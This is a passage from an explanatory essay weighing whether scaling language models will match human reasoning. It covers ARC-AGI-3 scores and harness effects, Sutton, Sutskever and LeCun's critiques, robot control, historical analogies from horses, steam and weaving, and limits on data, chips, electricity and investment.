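Here h is the number of actions a fairly efficient human tester needed, and a is the number the model needed. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that finishes only the first three at human efficiency scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, while one that finishes all five with twice as many actions as the human scores 25%.

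This makes the headline comparison with people slightly misleading. "Humans can solve 100%" means that at least two out of ten people finished each game, not that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the official records to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the scoring rule makes a score around 48% plausible.

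### From half a percent to 99.9%

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, neutral harness | ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3, medium effort (2025) | 53.0% | 3.0% | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | — | — | 0.5% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (by July 2026) | — | — | 7.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | — | — | 62.7% | 99.9% |
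| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | 98.5% | 95.8% | — | 100% |

The Opus 5 scores come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the GPT-6.2 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. GPT-6.2's 100% almost certainly belongs in the last column, because the best score with the neutral harness that November was 81.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports scores of around 20% for Anthropic's Fable models, between those of Sol and Opus 5.

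The two harnesses differ mainly in how much of the model's earlier work they keep. OpenAI noticed that the neutral harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play grew too long. OpenAI turned on two settings, one that kept the reasoning and another that summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

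Astra gained even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with the neutral harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with OpenAI's, at a cost of $18,817. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best neutral score. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many news reports did, because the scores came from different harnesses.

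Some harnesses help a model with specific games. One that researchers built with three public games in mind raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on a different one. Keeping a model's own reasoning doesn't give it that kind of help. People remember why they made their last move, so the 99.9% is arguably the fairer score to compare with theirs. ARC Prize replies that a general intelligence should manage with the neutral harness, where it can still choose which notes to keep. Both positions are reasonable, and much of Astra's learning depends on having a place to store what it learns.

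Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites two Stanford researchers who suspect companies of rerunning tests under slightly different settings until they get the best score. Astra's reported score rose from 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists to 99.9% at launch. ARC Prize lists both scores, for different levels of reasoning effort, so OpenAI appears to have published the best of six results. The lowest of the six was 96.7%, so choosing the best one made little difference.

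### Fewer moves than people

On 96% of levels, Astra with OpenAI's harness used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level, and on average it used 51.7% fewer. Once a leading model has understood a game, it plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected that models would still need much more exploration than people even when they won.

Measured by actions, Astra needs less experience than people on these games, but actions are only one measure of experience. Clicking takes a person almost no effort, and testers earned $5 for finishing a game however many clicks they used, so they had little reason to think before each one. Astra's best run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games. A tester cost about $13, plus the $5 for success.

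Chollet's own definition raises a deeper problem, because it requires a comparison to control for prior knowledge. *On the Measure of Intelligence* warns against using such a test on systems that know much more than the innate knowledge it assumes, and a model that has read most of the internet surely does. The designers tried to get around this by making every game new, but that may not be enough. ARC Prize believes that models had already absorbed the earlier tests, either by accident or by design. For example, Gemini 3 used the tests' standard colour code in its reasoning, although its prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. A company could likewise generate thousands of games resembling those in ARC-AGI-3 and train on them. No public evidence shows that OpenAI did this, but it would be one way to raise a score from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months.

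A right answer also doesn't prove that the solver has learned something it can use again. *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a model that finds the rule of an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can then apply it in closely related cases.

### Why ARC Prize does not call it general intelligence

ARC Prize calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declines to call it AGI. ARC Prize had said before launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and a definite way to win, so they leave out most of what makes the world difficult. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh adds that the test covers only one part of human intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently. He doubts that any single test will ever cover all of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the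 same concern about the whole series, which could end up measuring aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

These reservations are sound, but the result still counts against some earlier claims. In March, the ARC-AGI-3 paper argued that a model's reasoning, unlike a person's, is tied to what it knows about a subject. Six months later, Astra was working out games it had not seen before. It kept notes in a shorthand it had invented, with symbols for objects, positions and the order of its next moves.

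Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, took those notes as a sign that OpenAI's system was building explicit, symbolic models of the world. He had argued for nearly a decade that intelligent systems need such models, and he saw the notes as support for that view. He called the system impressive but said the key question was how robust this ability is. He expected trouble with open-ended tasks, and stressed that his assessment of Astra was very tentative because OpenAI had revealed so little about how it works.

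Marcus is right that symbols seem to help. But someone who expected scaling to be enough can cite the same notes, because a trained model produced the shorthand without anyone programming it for each game. People also write down algebra without having an algebra program in their heads. The notes therefore don't show whether engineers have to build symbolic machinery into a system or whether training will produce it.

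### Learning from experience

Sutton objects to what language models learn from. In another interview with Patel in 2025, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, while an animal learns what happens when it acts. He wants agents that pursue goals in the world and keep learning throughout their lives.

His best-known contribution to such agents is a method that he and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s, called temporal difference learning. The agent keeps an estimate V of how well things will go from each situation and corrects it after every step:

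V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

In this formula, s is the old situation, s′ is the new one and r is any reward received on the way. γ sets how much the future counts, and α sets how large each correction is. The term in brackets is the surprise, the difference between what the agent expected and what it found. Suppose a chess program estimates that it has a 70% chance of winning, but after its next move it estimates only 40%. It can lower its estimate for the earlier position without waiting for the game to end. Transformer recounts how researchers later discovered that the brain's dopamine system works in much the same way.

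R1-Zero learned from the results of its own attempts, so language models are not confined to imitation. Sutton's complaint applies better to models after release, when this learning normally stops. But the trial-and-error learning he proposes instead can take an enormous number of trials, and nobody has shown that it produces a quick learner when the agent starts from nothing.

Sutskever is concerned about generalization, or how well a learner does outside what it has practised. In the interview with Patel, he compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes the best at it. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first, only more so. This would explain why a model can win contests and still make elementary mistakes at work. He wants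 to find the principle that lets people generalize from so little, and expects the search to take research as well as large computers. Astra's results in unfamiliar games, which appeared ten months after he made this argument, are some evidence that the problem is shrinking.

### LeCun's alternative, step by step

LeCun argues that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. He also thinks a machine should learn to predict what will happen without predicting every detail. A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to predict how each leaf on a tree will move, which is impossible and rarely useful. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), is meant to ignore such details.

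1. The system takes a video and hides part of it.
2. A network called an encoder turns the visible part into a list of numbers that summarises it.
3. A second encoder does the same for the hidden part.
4. A predictor uses the first summary to guess the second.
5. Training reduces the difference between the guess and the actual summary.

Training reduces the distance between P(E(x), z) and E′(y), where E and E′ are the encoders, x and y are the visible and hidden parts of the video, P is the predictor, and z specifies which part is missing. The encoders could produce the same summary for every video, which would make prediction perfect but useless. A common way to prevent this is to make E′ a slowly updated copy of E that training doesn't adjust directly.

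Meta's researchers trained V-JEPA 2 this way in 2025, on more than a million hours of internet video. They then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a predictor of what each arm movement would do. Given a picture of the desired result, the system predicts a summary of the outcome for many possible series of movements. It picks the series whose summary is closest to the picture's, makes the first movement, and plans again. In laboratories absent from its training data, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place 65% to 80% of the time, taking about 16 seconds to plan each movement.

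Sixty-two hours is close to what a learner driver needs, so this is real progress in learning from little experience. But JEPA first trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times as long as LeCun's four-year-old has been awake. It has moved most of the data into an earlier stage, much as pretraining does for language models.

Adding a conventional planner is another option. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes research at Tufts University on robots that had to solve the Tower of Hanoi. With three blocks, a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural system. With four blocks, which none of the systems had practised, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the others failed completely. Planners are well suited to the Tower of Hanoi, so these results are weaker evidence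 about tasks such as folding laundry.

### Can a language model control a robot?

Transformer's article says that language models have read every book about driving and still can't drive. LeCun and others expect such failures from systems that learn mainly from text, and until the summer of 2026 they had good evidence for this view. In July, Anthropic tested general-purpose models on LIBERO, a set of tasks for a robot arm. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time when it controlled the arm directly, while a specialised robot model scored 86%.

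Astra came out about two months later. The newsletter Understanding Robots reports that on one task, putting a block into a bowl, Astra succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 5% for Claude Fable 5. Astra gives the exact positions for the robot's gripper, whereas earlier systems mostly used a language model to list the steps and left the movements to other software. It briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a ranking that includes specialised robot models. In demonstrations people posted online, it sliced cucumbers, painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge in five attempts and drove a car around a parking lot.

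This rules out the strong form of the claim, that a model of this type can't act in the physical world. It doesn't show that text alone was enough, because Astra also works with images and OpenAI hasn't said what else it learned from. The demonstrations are a biased sample too, since people post the ones that work.

Astra is also slow, stopping for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. π0, a specialised model with 3.3 billion parameters, needs 73 milliseconds to plan a full second of movement. When Claude Opus 5 had to remove a sheet of paper from a bowl before putting a block in it, it took seven minutes, while a specialised model took seven seconds. A robot that waits that long can't catch a falling cup or avoid someone who steps in front of it. Understanding Robots quotes Haoxiang You, a Yale doctoral student, as saying that the ability has shocked roboticists but is "not very useful"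 for now.

Faster chips or smaller models might fix the delay, but Astra is far too large to run on board a robot, and a robot has to work even when its internet connection fails. Specialised models are also becoming more general. In August, the companies Generalist and Skild both showed systems that could do a task after a single human demonstration. The systems learned the task from the demonstration in their input, much as a language model picks up a new word in conversation. Generalist's chief executive credits large amounts of physical data for much of the improvement.

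## What does the history of machines replacing labour show?

Machines have taken over work from animals and people without doing it the same way. A steam engine has no muscles, but after two centuries of small improvements, engines did almost everything that working horses had done. Many people who expect scaling to close the gap argue from such cases that a language model doesn't have to work like a person to match human reasoning, so a difference in kind need not hold models back.

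Comparing language models with the engines that replaced horses involves more than the difference in mechanism. It also depends on whether performance can be measured and how far it improves. People could measure engines and horses in the same unit, and engines kept improving until they were good enough. Reasoning may have no such unit, and nobody knows yet whether language models will become good enough.

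### How Watt compared an engine with a horse

In the 1770s James Watt sold steam engines to replace Thomas Newcomen's less efficient ones. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series from the University of Houston, explains that he planned to charge a royalty on the coal his customers saved. A brewer who used horses had no coal bill to reduce, so Watt had to describe his engine's work in terms of horses.

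By the usual account, he reckoned that a mill horse walked round a circle with a radius of 12 feet about 2.4 times a minute, pushing with a force of 180 pounds. Power is force times distance, divided by time:

180 × (2π × 12) × 2.4 ≈ 32,572 foot-pounds per minute

Watt rounded his estimate of a horse's power up to 33,000 foot-pounds per minute, according to The Chronicle of the Horse, and boasted to the brewer Samuel Whitbread that one of his engines could supply the power of 200 horses. One horsepower is the power needed to lift 550 pounds by one foot every second, or about 746 watts.

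A buyer who needed ten horsepower could now compare the cost of using horses with that of using an engine. The unit didn't measure a horse's other abilities, such as stepping over a ditch, living on grass or finding its own way home. These were irrelevant to turning a millstone but mattered on farms and in streets, where most horses worked.

### Two centuries of better engines

*The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (2026), by the economist Brad DeLong, gives the share of heat that successive steam engines turned into work. The last column below assumes that burning a kilogram of coal gives about 8 kilowatt-hours of heat.

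| Date | Engine | Efficiency | Coal needed for one horsepower for an hour |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| About 1750 | Newcomen | 0.5% | 19 kg |
| 1800 | Watt | 2% | 4.7 kg |
| 1850 | Corliss | 10% | 0.9 kg |
| 1900 | Best steam engines | 20% | 0.5 kg |

Efficiency rose fortyfold in 150 years, or about 28% a decade on average. For most of that time, the number of horses rose too. The United States had about six times as many horses and mules in 1900 as in 1840. Railways carried goods between towns, but horses hauled them to and from the station. Farmers also bought horse-powered reapers and harvesters, which sped up the mechanisation of farming before tractors did (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019, *Automation and New Tasks*). In England the number of working horses did not peak until 1901, at 3.25 million, after steam had taken over factory machinery and long-distance haulage.

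The American population of horses and mules peaked at about 26 million around 1915 and fell to about 3 million by 1960. Cars, lorries and tractors with internal combustion engines caused most of the decline. These engines were far lighter than the best steam engines of the same power and started quickly, though they were not much more efficient.

Steam engines improved for a century and a half, but horses kept most of their jobs on farms and in streets until another kind of engine replaced them. The example therefore fits rather poorly with the view that scaling in the narrow sense will be enough. It fits better with the broad view, that developers keep improving results by whatever method works, as they did when they added reinforcement learning.

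In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production, just as horses had lost theirs in farming. Tractors first reduced the horse's role and then eliminated it. A common reply appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain by trading even if one is better at everything, because each can do what it is relatively best at. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) reports that when he argued that AGI would not make human labour worthless, one of the most common objections was that horses must have had a comparative advantage too, yet tractors replaced them.

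The objection is good because comparative advantage guarantees only that some useful work remains, not that it pays enough to live on. If a horse could earn a dollar a day but cost two dollars to feed and stable, its owner would not keep it. Unlike horses, people can own the machines and vote on how to share the proceeds, but that affects who benefits from them, not what the machines can do.

### Jones's argument that displacement comes suddenly

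Andy Jones, an early Anthropic researcher, made the horse comparison popular again with his essay *Horses* (2025). He writes that engines improved by about 20% a decade for two hundred years with no effect on horses for most of that time, and that 90% of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950. He concludes that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly.

The number of horses fell more slowly than he suggests. Official counts put horses and mules on American farms at about 19 million in 1930 and just under 8 million in 1950, a drop of about 60%. But even the full decline took less than half a century, which is short compared with the history of the engine.

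Jones's other historical example is computer chess, where programs gained about 50 rating points a year. The rating system shows how steady gains can produce a sudden change in results. If a program's rating is d points above its opponent's, its expected score per game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chess program that started 1,200 rating points behind a grandmaster and gained 50 points a year would at first score 0.1% against the grandmaster. After eight years it would score 1%, an improvement the grandmaster would hardly notice. It would score 9% after 16 years and 91% after 32. *Step changes from steady progress* describes the same S-shaped curve and warns against mistaking the long flat part for a wide margin of safety.

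The calculation works only if the improvement is steady on a scale that predicts results. For AI, Jones points to the growth of capital spending. One reader of the essay correctly objected that spending is a different sort of measure from engine efficiency or a chess rating. Spending is an input, and doubling it does not guarantee a fixed gain in ability.

Jones also describes his own job. In 2024 he and other early employees answered about 4,000 technical questions a month from new staff. Claude became good enough to answer some of them that December, and within six months 80% of the questions had stopped reaching him. By then Claude was answering 30,000 a month. Answering questions was only part of his work, and people probably ask a machine many things they wouldn't bother a colleague with. Still, the extra demand for answers created no extra work for Jones.

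### Flying without flapping

People who tried to fly by flapping artificial wings failed for centuries. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley separated two jobs that a bird's wings do together. He proposed a fixed wing to hold the machine up and a separate device to push it forward, and the Wright brothers flew an aeroplane of that kind in 1903. The lift on a wing is:

L = ½ρv²SC

Here ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wing, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The formula applies to a gliding gull as well as to an aeroplane. Doubling the speed quadruples the lift, so an airliner can carry hundreds of tonnes on wings that don't flap, while the heaviest flying birds weigh around 20 kilograms.

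Aeroplanes overtook birds in speed and load, but they have never landed on a twig, gathered their own fuel or reproduced. In 2022 a young godwit flew about 13,500 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania without stopping, fuelled only by its body fat. Airlines did not need these abilities because their passengers only wanted to get somewhere.

The Wrights also measured the lift of many small wings in a wind tunnel, so they could tell which features of a bird's wing an aeroplane needed. AI researchers have no comparable theory of reasoning, so they can't tell whether learning from few examples is essential to it, as lift is to flight, or unnecessary, as flapping turned out to be.

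### Deep Blue's search and a grandmaster's judgement

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million chess positions a second, whereas a grandmaster examines very few and uses judgement to choose them.

Deep Blue needed an efficient search method as well as speed. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking 12 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means about 35^12 possible sequences. Deep Blue would have needed more than 500 years to examine them all. But when a program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies to that move. At best, this reduces the number of sequences to about 2 × 35^6, or 3.7 billion, which would have taken Deep Blue about 18 seconds. Deep Blue also contained a good deal of human knowledge, because grandmasters helped its designers decide how it should score a position.

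Deep Blue played chess as well as a grandmaster, but it could not explain a plan to a student or play draughts. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* treats it as a prime example of narrow AI, because such programs can't apply their skill to unrelated problems. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that search could replace judgement in chess, and that success at a task people find intellectually demanding may be weak evidence of ability at other tasks.

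The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1984 that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. A submarine crosses the ocean whether or not we call it swimming. The remark is most persuasive when everyone agrees on the result they want and can recognise it, as with a chess game or a checked proof, and less helpful for a diagnosis or a business plan, which are harder to check.

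### Why factories took forty years to electrify

Even a machine that is good enough may take decades to replace an older one. The economist Paul David studied the slow adoption of electricity in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). Edison opened central power stations in New York and London in the early 1880s. *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats*, which summarises David's work, reports that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* notes that these shares reached half only in the 1920s. Manufacturing productivity then began to grow much faster.

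In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. At first, many owners just replaced the engine with a large electric motor, which gained them little. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* explains that the large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines to suit the flow of work. This meant redesigning the equipment and often the building, and it rarely paid to scrap a plant that still worked. *On the Dynamo and Email* points out that one small motor per machine looks like the obvious design in hindsight.

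An observer in 1900 who judged electric motors by their share of factory power would have badly underestimated them. Similarly, if companies are slow to replace staff with language models, that is weak evidence about how well the models reason, though it does count against predictions that a capable model will quickly transform the economy. Such delays may be getting shorter. Finance & Development (2025), the International Monetary Fund's magazine, reports that computing raised productivity faster and by more than steam did in its early decades.

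### Weavers, tellers and the work that remains

During the nineteenth century, power looms automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers grew. The economist James Bessen explains in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that cheaper weaving lowered the price of cloth, and people bought so much more of it that factories needed more weavers. Because each yard took only a fiftieth of the labour, output had to grow more than fiftyfold for the number of jobs to rise.

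Whether this happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price, as Bessen (2018), in *Automation and Jobs*, argues. Suppose price falls in proportion to the labour each yard needs, l, and demand has elasticity e, so that the quantity sold is proportional to 1/l^e. Employment is then proportional to:

l^(1 − e)

If labour per yard halves, employment rises by about 41% when the price elasticity of demand, e, is 1.5 and falls by about 29% when e is 0.5. Demand for cloth eventually grew more slowly, and later improvements in machinery did reduce the number of jobs.

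*More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008) finds that much of the saving in labour came from skills weavers learned, such as looking after several looms at once, rather than from inventions. But the growing numbers of weavers it reports are for factory weavers. The spread of the power loom left many hand-loom weavers, who had worked at home, in poverty.

Bank tellers are Bessen's modern example. Between 1988 and 2004, cash machines helped reduce the number of tellers in an average American urban branch from 20 to 13, but banks opened 43% more urban branches. Together, these changes imply that urban teller jobs fell by about 7%, so the new branches made up for most of the loss. Teller jobs have since fallen much further, as customers began to bank on their phones and needed branches less.

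Something similar to the weavers' experience happened to horses before they lost their jobs. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts that a horse could pull 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road. That cut the horse labour needed per tonne by 98%, the same percentage by which the power loom cut the labour needed per yard of cloth. Some people predicted that far fewer horses would be needed, but trade grew and demand for horses held up or increased.

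The two cases ended differently because a power loom still needed a weaver, while a tractor needed no horse, so more demand for ploughing meant more tractors. Growing demand can therefore protect workers only while the machine leaves work for them to do. AI still leaves work for radiologists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, but Ethan Zuckerman reported in Prospect in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic used more than 250 AI models and employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. The examples of weavers and radiologists show that automating most of a job need not remove the worker, but they don't show whether models will eventually do the rest.

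### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could more easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that our ancestors evolved sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, so it feels hard to us even though it may take less computation.

Moravec's paradox suggests that machines don't master tasks in the order people find them difficult. A model that proves a theorem may still fail at something a toddler can do, which makes quick and complete replacement of human labour less likely. The remaining tasks may still be within reach, however. Moravec himself expected machines to master them once computers became powerful enough, and recent progress in controlling robots with general-purpose models lends his view some support.

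### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, draw on the history of electrification in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They class AI as a normal technology, like electricity and the internet, and expect it to have large effects, but over decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* distinguishes between developing new capabilities, building products that use them, people learning to use those products, and organisations and laws changing, each of which takes time and has its own obstacles. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that think before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

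Their main claim is that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, so a better test score does not refute it. They also doubt that many real tasks leave room for machines to surpass people as decisively as they did in chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Part of their reason is that people can use AI too, so better tools also improve human performance. This makes the prediction harder to test by comparing AI with a person working alone.

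AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most eager adopters, rather than the most cautious, will set the pace. It cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, although few hospitals have adopted modern AI for official tasks such as predicting sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such surveys often count mundane uses. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys evidently measured different things, and neither shows how much of a doctor's reasoning AI has taken over.

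The two sides also disagree about self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because companies had to collect experience on real roads without endangering people. Narayanan and Kapoor infer from this that AI will advance slowly wherever mistakes can do serious harm. AI Futures Project replies that the delay came from how inefficiently the systems learned, since teenagers learn to drive in months. If systems can learn from less experience, the delay should shrink. This reply is fair, but it assumes progress on sample efficiency, one of the gaps that scaling has yet to close.

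A deeper objection to the historical case for slow change is that AI might remove the obstacles to its own use. A sufficiently capable model might redesign a factory, which an electric motor could not do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out both arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many obstacles, such as regulation, lie outside the technology, so a better design can't remove them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects would not prove that AI is like earlier technologies, since even something unprecedented could start slowly.

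The evidence so far can't settle the question. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the data on jobs cover two years of a process that has historically taken decades. It also reports that several human advantages identified in 2023 and 2024 narrowed or disappeared while the paper was being written.

### Is intelligence a quantity?

Watt's customers could ask how many horses an engine replaced because power comes in amounts. Sam Altman has similarly written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Brock (2026) objects in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts.

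Brock relies on a distinction that the psychologist Joel Michell drew in 1997. A quantity must have an order, and its amounts must also add up. Power meets both conditions, since two equal horses pulling together supply about twice the power of one, but IQ has not been shown to. An IQ score measures how far someone is from the average of a group, so a person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as one who scores 70. Brock compares IQ with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

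Brock acknowledges a serious reply, which draws on the work of the psychologist Charles Spearman. In 1904 Spearman reported that children who scored high on one mental test usually scored high on the rest, and he inferred that a common factor lay behind all the scores. But he found this pattern in people, and machines can differ. A pocket calculator is far better than any child at arithmetic but can't read a sentence, and the abilities of language models are also much more uneven than people's.

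AI Futures Project answers the objection that intelligence isn't a single scale by citing a joke paper from 2017, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses the same kind of objection to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size isn't a single scale either, since a long, thin snake may be larger than a person by length and smaller by weight. Yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. By the same reasoning, a system far enough ahead of people would be more intelligent by any sensible measure.

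The jet is an easy case because it is larger in every way that matters. Today's models are ahead of most people on some tasks and behind on others. The joke therefore does not help us rank them now or predict whether further scaling will raise all their abilities together. Brock's objection is a good reason to distrust a line on a graph that runs from "preschooler" to "smart high schooler" and beyond.

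But machines can replace workers even if intelligence is not a quantity. Chess ratings don't add up either, since two players rated 1,400 are not equal to one rated 2,800, yet chess programs overtook every human player. Predicting whether a machine will replace people in a job only requires measuring how well it does that job and what it costs. METR's time horizon is probably the nearest thing to Watt's horsepower, because it describes a machine in terms of the human worker. Unlike horsepower, it doesn't carry over reliably from one kind of task to another.

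### What carries over to reasoning

Physical work was also easier to divide than mental work. The farmer already steered the horse and decided where to plough, so the tractor only had to take over the pulling. People can divide mental work in a similar way by choosing the problem, giving it to a model and judging the answer. A model could then take over much of the labour without matching everything a person does. Matching human reasoning as a whole is harder, because it includes choosing the problem and noticing when the answer is wrong.

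Historical cases refute the claim that a machine must work as we do to take over our work. Engines, aeroplanes and Deep Blue each succeeded while lacking abilities that horses, birds and human chess players have. But these cases can't show that language models will succeed at reasoning, partly because people choose such examples after seeing which machines succeeded. Inventors also built flapping machines that never flew usefully and steam carriages that failed to replace horses on the roads. Someone in 1850 who expected better steam engines to replace farm horses would have been right that machines would do it, but replacing them took about another century and a different kind of engine.

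## How long can scaling go on, and what do researchers expect?

Developers can keep scaling only as long as they can get more text, chips, electricity and money. Nobody knows exactly when any of these will run short, but electricity use and investment probably can't keep growing at recent rates much past the end of the decade. Better algorithms let developers get more from the same resources, and models now do part of the research that produces those algorithms. Forecasters disagree most about how much models will help with this research.

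### Training text

In the best-known estimate, from 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI put the usable stock of public, human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still gives those dates.

The stock of text could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, but how long it lasts depends more on how fast training sets grow. If the largest training set has 30 trillion tokens and training sets grow 2.5-fold a year, developers would reach 100 trillion tokens in a little over a year, 300 trillion in two and a half years, and 1,000 trillion in just under four. If training sets grew only 1.5-fold a year, they would take almost six years to reach 300 trillion. Outsiders can't measure the current rate, because the leading companies no longer disclose how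 much text they use.

Villalobos's group has already moved the date once. In 2022 it expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, but it later found that carefully filtered web pages were about as useful as books and articles, and that models could usefully train on the same text several times. The figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes that repetition, so developers can't count it as extra supply.

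### What synthetic text can replace

Developers can also train on synthetic data, meaning text that models write. If a model's output replaces human text entirely, rare material tends to disappear. Suppose a fact appears in one document out of 10,000, and a model writes 10,000 new documents, each with the same 1-in-10,000 chance of containing it. There is a 37% chance that none of them will contain the fact, in which case a successor trained only on those documents could not learn it.

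Keeping real text in the training data avoids the worst of this. Stanford HAI finds that mixing real and synthetic text can make pretraining five to ten times faster in some cases, but doesn't produce a better model than training on real text. Training on synthetic text alone has worked for small models and narrow tasks, such as classifying text. Nobody has yet shown that it can make up for a shortage of human text when pretraining a large general model.

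Synthetic data works better in the later stages of training when a program can check it, as one did with R1-Zero's answers. The check adds information the model did not have. A shortage of text therefore threatens narrow scaling more than broad scaling, although reinforcement learning needs a supply of problems with checkable answers.

### Chips and electricity

At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had a combined capacity equal to about 17.1 million Nvidia H100 processors. Stanford HAI estimates that this capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The estimate relies on company revenues and analysts' reports, so the trend is more reliable than the exact count. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes virtually all the leading chips, and three companies make most of the fast memory they need. An earthquake or a blockade could interrupt scaling well before the world ran out of capacity to build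 factories.

Electricity may be a tighter limit. The power capacity of AI data centres rose from 13.5 to 29.6 gigawatts during 2025, which is nearly as much as New York state uses at peak demand. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach almost 1,500 gigawatts by the end of 2030, or roughly 40% of the electricity the world uses now. More efficient chips won't prevent this by themselves, because the computation that leading chips do per watt has grown only about tenfold in a decade, or 26% a year.

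These figures describe the whole industry, but scaling in the narrow sense depends on the largest single training run. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a company could probably train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4. They expected electricity to be the tightest limit, followed by chips. Their estimate covers only technical feasibility, and local opposition could make such a training run harder to achieve. Constantin (2026) notes in the *Stanford AI100 report* that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November.

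### Money

Companies around the world invested $581.7 billion in AI in 2025, 130% more than in 2024, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026). At that growth rate, the total would reach about $7 trillion in 2028, around 6% of the world's economic output. The 2025 figure includes deals such as takeovers and funding rounds, so it is only a rough guide to what developers can spend on computing. Even so, investors are unlikely to keep more than doubling their spending each year for long unless AI starts to pay for itself.

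Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In 2026 it had been growing at a pace that would multiply it by eight over a full year. But this growth doesn't show that the companies are profitable, because a company can sell a great deal of computing for less than it costs.

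A lack of funding could constrain scaling before any physical limit does, and with less warning. Investors can change their minds in a week, whereas an electricity shortage develops over years as data centres wait for power stations.

### Getting more from the same inputs

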